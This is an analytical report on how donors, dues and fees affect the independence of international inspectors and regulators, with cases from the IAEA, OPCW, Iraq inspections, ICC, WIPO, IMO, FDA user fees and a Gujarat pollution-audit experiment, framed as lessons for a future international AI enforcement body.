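Organisations already have some defences against donor control. The WHO's 2016 framework for dealing with outside bodies bars private companies from paying for its standard-setting. No equivalent rule covers governments, so WHO officials try to find several donors for such work, and the legal office screens governments' gifts for improper conditions. Outsiders cannot tell how well this works, because the WHO publishes who gave money and how much, but not what the donor earmarked it for or which other conditions it attached.

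Daugirdas doubts that unwritten rules can last. Officials who ask for money negotiate from a weak position, and each exception makes the next one seem more normal. Many of the people expected to apply the rules do not stay long enough to learn them. In 2012, about 45 per cent of the people working for UN organisations were not regular staff.

She therefore argues for written rules and outlines several options:

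- a list of prohibited conditions;
- a requirement that earmarks fit the budget or strategy that members have approved;
- a minimum number of donors for each project;
- a ceiling on the share of a project that one donor may fund;
- rules on who must approve a gift, and on disclosing its conditions.

She does not propose specific numbers. She thinks it is too early to draft amendments to any organisation's financial regulations because outsiders know so little about current practice, and she wants organisations to disclose and discuss that practice first.

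The World Bank already has a version of the list of prohibited conditions. It bars donors from telling a pooled fund which countries to avoid, which would rule out the sanctions clauses that some donors have tried to attach to gifts to the WHO. The WHO has a version of the budget rule. Its members now cap the voluntary money it may collect, in total and for each main category of work, so a donor cannot expand a favoured programme without limit.

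Requiring a minimum number of donors would do little by itself, since one donor could still pay for nearly everything while nine others made token gifts. A cap on each donor's share would be much stronger, but it could cost the organisation a great deal of money. Suppose no donor could supply more than a quarter of an office's budget. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which has relied mostly on Qatar and Saudi Arabia, could not have met that rule. If it had $100 million, with $80 million from those two governments and $20 million from others, each of the two could give only $10 million under the cap. The budget would fall to $40 million unless other donors gave more.

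A ceiling also doesn't protect an office from donors who act together. Under the same rule, two governments with the same aims could still provide half the money. Even so, the ceiling would be an improvement for a body that judges its members, because no single government could remove more than a quarter of the budget by withdrawing its contribution.

Daugirdas does not want organisations to give up voluntary money. It can arrive quickly in an emergency and keep work going when members withhold their dues, as the World Bank's donors showed in the 1990s. She also recognises that organisations compete for gifts. If strict rules made one body's standards more trustworthy, other bodies might copy the rules, but donors might equally move their money to whichever body scrutinised them least. Donors could also make their demands in conversation instead of in writing, so that disclosure rules would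 not cover them. World Bank staff who quietly honour earmarks that the Bank forbids already work with donors in much this way.

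## What happens when a body must inspect the states that pay for it?

Governments usually want the projects that trust funds pay for, but they often do not want inspections, because an inspector's conclusions can lead to sanctions, prosecution or war. The government under inspection is normally a member of the inspecting body, so it votes on the inspectors' budget and owes part of it. Six bodies do, or did, the work closest to that of a world AI enforcer.

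| Body | What it checks | Who pays | Penalty for a member that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | That states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons | Members' dues, plus gifts | Loses its vote after two years |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | That states destroy their chemical weapons and make no more | Members' dues, plus gifts; states with weapons repay the cost of checking them | Loses its vote after two years |
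| UNSCOM, 1991–1999 | Iraq's banned weapons | Governments that lent staff and equipment; later, Iraqi oil money too | None |
| UNMOVIC, 1999–2007 | Iraq's banned weapons | A fixed share of Iraqi oil sales | None |
| International Criminal Court (ICC) | Whether individuals committed war crimes, genocide and similar crimes | Members' dues, plus gifts | Loses its vote after two years |
| UN human rights inquiries | Abuses in particular countries | Mainly the UN's regular budget | Loses its General Assembly vote after two years |

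### Who pays for nuclear inspections

The IAEA calls its inspections safeguards. About 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks a year, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026). Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each then signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, explains that the agency must apply those agreements and its members must pay for them through the regular budget. In 2024, members' assessed contributions made up €423.3 million of the IAEA's €724.1 million in revenue, or 58 per cent, according to its accounts.

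The IAEA calculates each member's share of the safeguards budget separately from its share of the rest of the budget. Both shares start from the UN's scale of assessments, adjusted because the IAEA has fewer members than the UN. Poorer members long received a further discount on safeguards, called shielding, and richer members made up the difference. In 2000, members decided to phase out the discount. The IAEA counted 110 members whose discount began to shrink only in 2008.

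Members had considered other ways to divide the cost. A 1990 list of options published by the IAEA included charging states by the number of their nuclear plants or by the number of days inspectors spent there. The most-inspected countries would then have paid the most. But charging for inspections would give governments a reason to want fewer of them. The agency still divides the cost mainly by national income.

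Many developing countries have little nuclear material to inspect and care more about the IAEA's help with medicine, farming and power. In 1995 they argued that members should finance this help "on the same footing" as safeguards, according to the agency. A government that wants more money for inspectors therefore often has to offer more for technical help too.

The IAEA has a policy against using voluntary contributions for inspectors' salaries, according to WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, which describes a review by the US Congress's auditors. The policy keeps any one government from paying an inspector's wages, but it also means that the regular budget limits the number of inspectors. Carlson and Tilemann blame that budget's slow growth on the Geneva Group, a club of large, mostly Western contributors that has pressed UN bodies since the 1980s to freeze their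 budgets. As at the WHO, the same governments then gave voluntary money to the programmes they cared about.

Governments also lend the agency "cost-free experts", specialists whom their own governments pay. They mostly supply technical expertise that the agency cannot afford to hire, but the agency pays its inspectors itself.

### Inspecting Iran with voluntary money

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the IAEA new work in the middle of a budget period. Iran accepted strict limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA had to check those limits constantly. The agency estimated the cost at €9.2 million a year. Governments first paid for this with donations, and members later moved part of the cost into the regular budget.

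The rest continued to depend on donors. Radio Farda, an American-funded broadcaster, reported in *آمریکا یک میلیون دلار برای کمک به آژانس* that in November 2023 the agency needed another €2.2 million for its work in Iran, and that the United States gave €1 million and urged others to supply the remainder. The United States had left the deal five years earlier. One of Iran's chief opponents was paying for almost half of the extra work, which made it easy for Iran to allege bias.

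The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings on Iran did not follow the position of the United States, its largest funder. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and called it a failure. For more than a year afterwards, the agency's inspectors kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's limits on enriched uranium. They reported a breach in July 2019, after Iran had openly announced one.

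Iran has obstructed IAEA inspectors far more than any payer has. It withdrew the accreditation of about a third of the core inspection group in 2023. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and since then Iran has given the agency almost no access. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency in November that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat.

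### The agency's cash

The IAEA came close to running out of money in September 2023. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the governing board that within a month he would be unable "to pay salaries or for the lights". Members owed more than €200 million, and 44 per cent were behind on their payments, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Grossi said the only similar shortage had come in 1995.

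Late payment caused trouble again two years later. In November 2025 the EU (2025) told the board that the agency was seriously short of cash, although every EU member had paid in full. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations unless it received large payments soon. Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the budget, roughly $250 million, and have increasingly paid late. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay on time and gain no advantage from it.

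Carlson and Tilemann call the payment delays "bullying behaviour" and warn that they could distort the agency's priorities. They describe real harm, in postponed and cancelled activities, but do not identify any conclusion that the agency changed. They add that the rule removing a member's vote after two years has so far deterred long defaults. As at the UN, that rule still lets a large contributor pay very late.

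Grossi has been gentle with the largest debtor, the United States. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports that in August 2026 he said he did not find the American decision to withhold money from the UN "illogical", though he added that dues are an obligation. He was then a candidate for UN secretary-general, and the United States can veto any candidate, so its veto explains his tact at least as well as its money does.

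### States that pay for checks on their own weapons

The OPCW carries out the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Members pay most of its budget, in shares set by a scale like the UN's. But under the convention's Articles IV and V, a state that holds chemical weapons, or factories for making them, must pay to destroy them and repay the organisation for checking that it has done so. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* lists these repayments among the organisation's main sources of income, along with members' dues and unspent money from earlier years.

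The rule puts the cost on the states that created the need for inspection. It also gives them a reason to destroy their weapons quickly, because their bills end when the weapons are gone. But a state may be unable to pay. Syria joined in 2013, during its civil war, and said it could not afford the work, so other governments financed much of it through trust funds and gifts in kind.

The income also ends when the rule succeeds. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the last declared stockpile was gone by 2023, so the organisation now relies more heavily on dues to guard against new weapons.

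### The fight over naming attackers

For most of its history, the OPCW could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but could not say who. From 2016, a joint panel with the UN named users in Syria, until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in late 2017. Britain then took the matter to the OPCW's members. In June 2018, more than two thirds of those voting agreed to give the organisation a team of ten specialists to identify attackers, despite opposition from Russia, Iran and Syria (The Moscow Times, *Russia-Backed Move to Curb Powers of Chemical Weapons Watchdog Fails*).

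Russia argued that the convention gives the organisation no power to assign blame. After it lost the vote, it fought over the budget. Members normally adopt the budget by consensus, and each budget vote gives an opponent another chance. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed postponing the team's work and lost by 82 votes to 30, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*. Russia then refused to accept a budget that included the team, so members put the budget to a vote and passed it by 99 to 27.

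When asked about hints that Russia might stop paying or even leave, a Russian official promised "a comprehensive response", Viet Nam News' *Russia warns of split in chemical arms body* reported. A year later Russia had fewer allies. The 2020 budget of almost €71 million, which included funding for the team, passed by 106 votes to 19, according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*.

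In its first report, in April 2020, the team blamed the Syrian government for sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017 (al-bab, *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons*, 2021). In 2021 Russia tried to have the paragraphs about the team removed from the organisation's annual report (The Trench, *OPCW*). In 2022 its ambassador still called the team "illegitimate" when he explained Shulgin's vote against the budget.

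Ambassador Alexander Shulgin also objected that the budget broke the zero-growth principle. The Russian Federation (2023) complained that the team drew on both gifts and the regular budget.

Russia failed partly because it had too few votes. Without consensus, a budget needs two thirds of the votes cast, so opponents need more than a third to block it. Russia's side got 21 per cent in 2018 and 15 per cent in 2019. Russia also paid less than 3 per cent of the dues, so its threat to stop paying was weak. The fight still strained the organisation, and SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* describes "high levels of institutional stress" there in 2019.

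### A pause in December 2026

The United States could unintentionally disrupt the OPCW's work, which Russia tried and failed to do deliberately. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of its €17 million dues for 2026, according to a chemical-weapons specialist quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). On 23 November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget and had used up its €8 million reserve. She asked every division to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). If the United States had still not paid the rest of its dues by then, it owed about two thirds of the €20 million gap, and other members owed the remainder.

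The pause comes at a bad time for Syria, where inspectors and the new government have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and are preparing to destroy them. It covers deployments there, even though donations pay for part of them. Missions to Damascus also need the headquarters, which dues support. Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but both sums went to trust funds for specific purposes, such as Syria and training, and cannot fill the general gap, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026).

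The United States' underpayment to the OPCW was not a response to a finding against it. The American government wanted the organisation's work in Syria, and in November 2025 it urged other members to fill a €6 million gap in the trust fund for that work (United States, 2025). The State Department told the Washington Post in October that it supports the OPCW's mission and wants it to use its budget as efficiently as possible (relayed in ПРАЙМ, *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP*, 2026). That request is too vague for the organisation to satisfy. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the department had itself described the agencies as directly advancing American national security.

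### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. The IAEA took on the nuclear part. UNSCOM received no money from members' dues. Governments lent it inspectors and kept paying their salaries, the United States flew U-2 spy planes for it, and Germany supplied helicopters. This support let the new commission put weapons experts in the field within months.

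The inspectors on loan to UNSCOM still had employers at home, and some came from intelligence services. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq's leaders. According to the Washington Post, American technicians had hidden equipment in the radio relays for UNSCOM's cameras and used it to intercept Iraqi military messages, without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Iraq had complained of spies for years, often as an excuse for blocking inspections, and now had evidence for part of the complaint. The inspectors had left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

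In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees on UN salaries. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC lost some experienced people because of this change, and it had to recruit and train inspectors before it could enter Iraq.

UNMOVIC was funded by 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil sales under the UN's oil-for-food programme, which had serious audit failures in other areas. That share of the programme's total sales, about $64 billion between 1996 and 2003, comes to roughly $500 million. Buyers paid into a UN account, so Iraq could not refuse to pay for its own inspectors. It could cut off the money only by stopping exports, as it did for a month in 2002, and that cost Iraq far more than it cost the inspectors. UNSCOM had also drawn on oil sales in its last two years, but governments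 still lent it staff, so a secure income was not enough to keep it independent.

UNMOVIC's inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002, when the United States and Britain wanted evidence of banned weapons. By March 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, had reported finding no stockpiles and asked for months more to inspect. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, although the United States paid about a quarter of his agency's regular budget. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and their own later search found no stockpiles.

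After losing access to Iraq, UNMOVIC kept its funding but could not inspect anything there for the four years until the Security Council closed it in 2007.

Today's inspectorates still accept some staff paid for by governments. The United States (2024) told the OPCW that it funds junior posts for people from under-represented regions, which widens the staff and earns goodwill. Organizations can also withhold posts to penalize states. According to Human Rights Watch, the International Labour Organization cancelled a senior American official's appointment as its deputy head because the United States was late with its payments.

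### The International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals, and its member states pay for it. The United States, Russia and China are not members, but they sit on the UN Security Council, which can refer crimes in a non-member country to the court. It did so for Darfur, in Sudan, in 2005 and for Libya in 2011. The court's statute allows the UN to help pay for such cases if the General Assembly approves. The United States opposed UN funding, and both resolutions left the cost to the court's members and voluntary contributors.

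The Council had therefore given the court two large investigations without any money. In December 2014 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council she was suspending active investigation in Darfur and moving resources to other cases. She mainly blamed the Council's failure to secure arrests, so money was only part of the reason. Work resumed after a militia leader surrendered in 2020, and the judges convicted him in October 2025.

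The opposite happened with Ukraine. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, asked governments to make donations and lend specialists, and they responded quickly. In May he sent a team of 42, including Dutch experts, to Ukraine in what was then the court's largest field deployment. In March 2023 the judges issued an arrest warrant for President Vladimir Putin. Khan said the new money could support all his investigations, so it was not formally tied to Ukraine. But donors gave in line with their foreign policy, and other conflicts had not prompted a comparable rush of support. The money probably made the investigation faster and larger, but nothing suggests that it decided the warrant, since the judges rule on the evidence and are paid from members' dues.

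The United States has put pressure on the court through sanctions rather than funding. In February 2025, after the judges issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, President Trump authorised sanctions on court officials. His government sanctioned Khan and, later that year, several judges and deputy prosecutors. Americans may not provide sanctioned people with money, goods or services, and foreign banks and suppliers often comply too because they need access to the American market. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and that his British bank accounts were frozen. Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court.

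Sanctions of this kind do not reduce the court's income, but they make the money hard to use, so a larger reserve would not help. They also let a government that pays no dues interrupt the court's work. They had not led the court to reverse its decision by July 2025, when the judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrants.

### Human rights inquiries without staff

UN human rights inquiries rely mainly on the UN's regular budget, so they were directly affected by the cash shortage that followed when the United States withheld payments and China paid late. Human Rights Watch reports that many teams are working with 40 to 60 per cent of their budgeted staff. The UN Human Rights Council set up an inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in February 2025, but the inquiry hired its first team members only in June 2026. The UN human rights office carried out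 5,000 monitoring missions in 2025, down from 11,000 the year before.

The shortage and the hiring freeze affected the whole UN, so they are not evidence that anyone wanted to stop the Congo inquiry in particular. China and Russia try to cut human rights posts in budget talks, most recently over the 2026–27 peacekeeping budget. But a government that dislikes an inquiry may not need to win such cuts if the UN cannot afford to hire the investigators.

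### Work that stopped, and findings that changed

A lack of money has stopped or delayed work in many cases, including the inquiries in Congo, the OPCW's pause and the IAEA's cancelled activities. Cases in which a payer's money changed what inspectors concluded are much harder to find, and the closest documented examples involve other kinds of decisions.

In September 1982 the IAEA's members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor. The United States walked out and suspended its payments. It returned in 1983, after Blix, who then led the agency, confirmed that Israel remained a full member. Withholding payments helped settle a dispute about membership, not about an inspection.

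In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, of mismanagement, campaigned to remove him, and threatened to withhold its dues, which made up 22 per cent of the budget. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The episode shows that a large payer can help remove the person in charge of inspections, though American diplomatic pressure may have mattered as much as the dues.

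The ICC's investigation in Afghanistan is a more ambiguous case. In 2019 judges refused to open it, partly because they thought it would use up scarce resources with little chance of success. Appeal judges overruled them in 2020, and that year the United States imposed sanctions on Bensouda. In September 2021 Khan announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give lower priority to alleged crimes by American and Afghan government forces. He cited limited resources and the gravity of the other crimes. Those may have been his real reasons, but a shortage of money also gave him a respectable reason to set aside the part of the case that was most dangerous to the court.

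In the best-known dispute over an inspection finding, two former OPCW inspectors said that managers had suppressed doubts about whether attackers used chlorine in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. The organisation's head rejected their account. The inspectors also complained about a meeting with American officials, but they did not claim that anyone had threatened the budget.

Ban Ki-moon's removal of the Saudi-led coalition from the UN's list of parties that harm children remains the clearest case of money changing a published judgement, though Ban did not retract the underlying facts. One case in which an official admitted the reason is thin evidence. Such pressure may seldom work, or officials may seldom admit to it.

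The record of findings also omits conclusions that inspectors never reached. A team with half its staff has to choose which villages to visit and which witnesses to leave for later. If the Congo inquiry had hired investigators in early 2025, they might have recorded killings for which the evidence has since disappeared. Its eventual report could be entirely accurate and still contain less about some of the perpetrators than a fully staffed team would have found.

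## Are bodies that live on fees freer?

The chemical weapons inspectors had to plan a pause in their work because governments were late with their dues. Governments have a much harder time withholding money from a self-financing body, which gets its income from fees, levies, lending or investments. But its member governments still choose its head, approve its budget and set its charges, and whoever pays the fees may gain the influence that governments lose.

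### Patents and satellites

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) lets an inventor file one international patent application instead of a separate one in each country. This keeps the inventor's claim open in more than 150 countries for about two and a half years, and national offices then decide whether to grant a patent. WIPO's unaudited accounts for 2024–25 show income of CHF 976.4 million, 95 per cent of it from fees (WIPO, 2026). Patent applicants paid CHF 742.4 million and trademark applicants CHF 169.9 million, while member states' dues came to CHF 36.5 million, less than 4 per cent of income.

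WIPO had net assets of CHF 884.3 million at the end of 2025, equal to a little over two years' spending, although part of that is in buildings. The UN's main reserve covers less than four weeks of spending. Applicants filed 6.9 per cent fewer international patent applications than WIPO had forecast for 2024 and 2025, but its patent income still came within 0.2 per cent of the forecast.

Governments therefore have almost no power to interrupt WIPO's work by withholding dues. Applicants now have some power to do so, mostly as a group. Applicants from China, the United States and Japan filed 63 per cent of the 275,900 applications in 2025, according to *PCT Filings Continue to Rise in 2025*, a summary by the law firm OBWB. Huawei filed the most, 7,523. At WIPO's average income of about CHF 1,350 per application, those bring in around CHF 10 million a year, more than half of what all the member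 states pay in dues. Huawei still has little leverage, because that is only about 2 per cent of WIPO's income and the company would have to file country by country if it stopped using the system.

The greater risk is that a body comes to share the interests of those who pay its fees. WIPO earns more when people file more patents, so it has a reason to favour strong patent protection. Developing countries and campaigners made this complaint in the 2000s, and in 2007 members adopted a Development Agenda to make WIPO's work more useful to poorer countries. WIPO now classes CHF 168.3 million, over a fifth of its spending in 2024–25, as development expenditure. Countries whose inventors pay WIPO almost nothing have used their votes to help decide how it spends fees paid by companies elsewhere.

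Rich governments use their votes too, as the United States did in two cases at WIPO where its dues had nothing to do with the result. In 2015 it held up agreement on WIPO's budget over the Lisbon system, a small register of regional product names such as Tequila. The register ran a deficit, which WIPO covered from other income. Members approved the budget after the register's members promised to find a way to close the deficit. In 2020 the American government campaigned against a Chinese candidate to lead WIPO, and Daren Tang of Singapore beat her by 55 votes to 28 in the committee that nominates the head.

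The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, uses fees more narrowly. Its money comes mainly from members' contributions, but it also charges for processing satellite filings, the notices by which governments claim frequencies and orbits for their operators. According to ITU's *Cost recovery for the processing of satellite network filings*, it invoiced CHF 8.03 million for this in 2025. The previous year's report gave CHF 9.68 million.

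Satellite operators can get international recognition for their frequencies only through ITU, so ITU ought to be able to charge them what the work costs. Its fees have not covered that cost since 2021, because filings have grown in number and complexity and the fees have not kept up. ITU's *Satellite network filings* reports that the regular budget has covered the difference, contrary to the members' resolution. The dues of countries with few satellites therefore help pay for the filings of countries with many. Full cost recovery would end that subsidy and give operators a stronger claim to a say in how ITU does the work.

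A monopoly on a service secures an organisation's income only if its members let it charge enough. ITU's members set its fee for satellite network filings, and they disagree about raising it. ITU's *Satellite network filing cost recovery and indirect costs* (2025) records that the United States endorsed an expert group's proposed changes in 2025. Russia, Armenia and Belarus want operators to stop paying for indirect costs, such as overheads, according to ITU's *Improvement of cost recovery mechanism for satellite network filings* (2026). In 2026 the ITU Council's finance working group made recommendations on other matters but reported that it had failed to produce one on the fee.

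### Lenders and their customers

The World Bank's main lending arm, like other development banks, covers its costs mostly with income from its loans and investments. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) does too, but its members supply deposits called quotas instead of buying shares.

Borrowers can take their business away, though. Brazil repaid the IMF early in December 2005, Argentina did so the next month, and others followed. Interest from these borrowers had paid for much of the IMF's work, including research and the surveillance of countries that had not borrowed. In 2008 the IMF decided to cut about 380 posts and to sell 403 tonnes of its gold to create an endowment. The sale needed 85 per cent of members' votes. The United States held about 17 per cent, so the sale could not go ahead until Congress agreed in 2009.

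The financial crisis brought borrowers back to the IMF. It has since built up reserves of about 25 billion in its own unit of account (more than $30 billion), mainly to absorb losses if a borrower defaults. Governments with votes on the IMF's board still decide what borrowers pay. In October 2024 the board cut borrowing costs by 36 per cent, or about $1.2 billion a year.

A development bank's shareholders regain their influence whenever it asks them for more capital. In 2018 the World Bank's members agreed to put another $7.5 billion into its main lending arm. The Trump administration supported the increase after the Bank accepted higher charges for its richer borrowers, including China, and limits on salary growth.

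The same negotiations were the background to a dispute over the Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, concluded that staff had altered China's data in 2017 under pressure from the Bank's leaders, raising its rank from 85th to 78th. The firm noted that management was then preoccupied with the capital increase and expected China to play an important part in it. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and now heads the IMF, denied the findings about her, and the IMF's board reviewed the evidence and kept her in the job. The Bank discontinued *Doing Business*. If the law firm was right, a body with a secure income changed a published ranking while it was hoping for more capital, without any government withholding money.

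### Charging by the ship and the tonne

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which writes safety and pollution rules for shipping, divides its dues mainly by the size of each member's merchant fleet. Its budget for 2026 and 2027 is £87.4 million, of which members will contribute £76.8 million, according to the IMO. The formula only divides a total that members have already set. When an owner moves a ship from Panama's register to Liberia's, Panama's bill falls and Liberia's rises, but the IMO receives the same amount.

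This formula shifts financial leverage from rich countries with small fleets to countries with large ship registers. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships, and each owes the IMO more than the United States does. Marine Link's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the ten largest flag states, five of which run open registers, account for about 70 per cent of the world's commercial fleet.

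Members also pay promptly. They paid 98 per cent of the dues for 2024, according to Ships and Ports' *IMO to Spend £86.88m in 2026 and 2027*. One likely reason is that the largest payers earn fees from the ships that determine their bills. Another is that the IMO's treaty removes a member's vote after one year of arrears, compared with two years at the UN.

Paying large dues does not guarantee a state a seat on the IMO Council, the smaller body that the Assembly elects to supervise the organization's work. Marine Link's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025) reports that Britain successfully lobbied other members to keep Russia off it. A government that pays little can still exert pressure. In October 2025 the United States threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against governments that supported a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, and members voted by 57 to 49 to postpone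 the decision for a year. Because of tonnage dues, the IMO already depended little on American money, but this did not protect its other members from American tariff threats.

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate people for oil spills from tankers, go further and charge companies. The main fund levies contributions on any company or other entity that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil in a member state in a year (IOPC Funds, 2025). The founding treaty counts companies under common control together, so an importer cannot avoid the levy by dividing its cargoes among subsidiaries.

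Oil importers pay the levy directly, so finance ministries cannot withhold it. Governments still control the funds, because the members' assembly sets the levy and each government has to report which companies received oil. If a government doesn't report, its importers may not get a bill. A supplementary fund, which offers victims more compensation, guards against members that contribute very little. It assumes that every member receives at least a million tonnes of oil a year and charges the government itself for any shortfall.

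### Drug companies and the speed of review

Some regulators get their income from the firms whose products they may have to refuse. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have had to pay towards the review when they ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a medicine. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. In return, the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a deadline, normally ten months, or six for medicines that might be a major advance. Fees now provide about two thirds of its budget for human medicines.

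A single company gains little power over the FDA from its fee, because it owes the money whatever the agency decides and cannot sell the medicine in the United States without approval. The industry as a whole has more power, because the law authorizing the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials negotiate the deadlines and other commitments with the industry's trade associations, and Congress then votes on the fees. The current law expires in September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers.

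The fees made reviews faster. In 2002 US congressional auditors found that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. They also found that 3.1 per cent of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 had been withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 per cent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Some of the speed-up would probably have happened without the fees, since approval times were already falling before 1992.

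Researchers disagree about how faster reviews affect drug safety. The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to medicines had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of no more than 56,000. Also in 2008, the economist Mary Olson found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths, after they went on sale. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang also studied side-effect reports but found no such link with review time.

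Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA scientists replied that the data contained errors and that the pattern disappeared once they corrected them. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used revised data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

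Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure safety. Safety withdrawals are so rare that a handful of drugs can change the result. Side-effect reports are plentiful, but doctors send them in voluntarily and send more about widely used drugs. Comparing the years before and after 1992 also picks up everything else that changed, such as the growing number of medicines that went on sale first in the United States, where their problems then came to light. Carpenter's method avoids this by comparing drugs under the same law, but drugs whose reviews run up to the deadline may have been doubtful from the start.

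None of these studies shows that the FDA approved a drug to please the company that paid. An earlier study by Carpenter and others (2003) found that reviews sped up as the FDA hired more staff, and that it made no apparent difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff. The drug companies' influence came from bargaining over deadlines. If Congress had imposed the same deadlines on taxpayer-funded reviewers, they would probably have rushed about as much before each one.

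### The factory auditors of Gujarat

FDA reviewers work for the government, and companies cannot choose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system in which the inspected firm chose its inspector.

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. The rules had safeguards from the start. The board certified auditors and could strike off dishonest ones, each audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running.

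Factories shopped for lenient auditors anyway. In a 2012 draft of the article, Duflo and colleagues report that a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. A thorough audit cost around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, and most of the factories were textile plants. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back on auditing or given it up to work as consultants.

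The trial covered the 2009 and 2010 audits of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 with the old one.

| | 240 plants, old system | 233 plants, new system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool that the researchers had raised |
| Fee per audit | Whatever the two agreed, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in 2009; between 35,000 and 52,500 in 2010, depending on accuracy |
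| Back-checks | Only a sample at the end, for comparison | A random fifth of readings, in both years |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college visited the plant unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same points. Auditors knew that back-checks could happen but not at which plants. In 2010 the researchers used the results to set auditors' pay. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The pollution board saw only aggregated results, so a bad back-check could not lead to a fine for the plant.

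Under the old system, an audit report was 29 percentage points more likely than a back-check to put a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors typically wrote down a figure just below the limit when the true figure was above it. They lied most about the pollutants for which the board was most likely to punish a plant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about four fifths. By the end, auditors' average readings in plants under the new system were not significantly lower than those from back-checks.

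The plants then polluted less. In a separate survey between April and July 2011, engineers measured emissions at plants under both systems and found fewer heavy polluters under the new one. The reductions came mainly in water pollution and at the plants with the worst readings, where the board was most likely to impose heavy penalties. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. Accurate audits might reduce pollution less where a regulator seldom punishes polluters.

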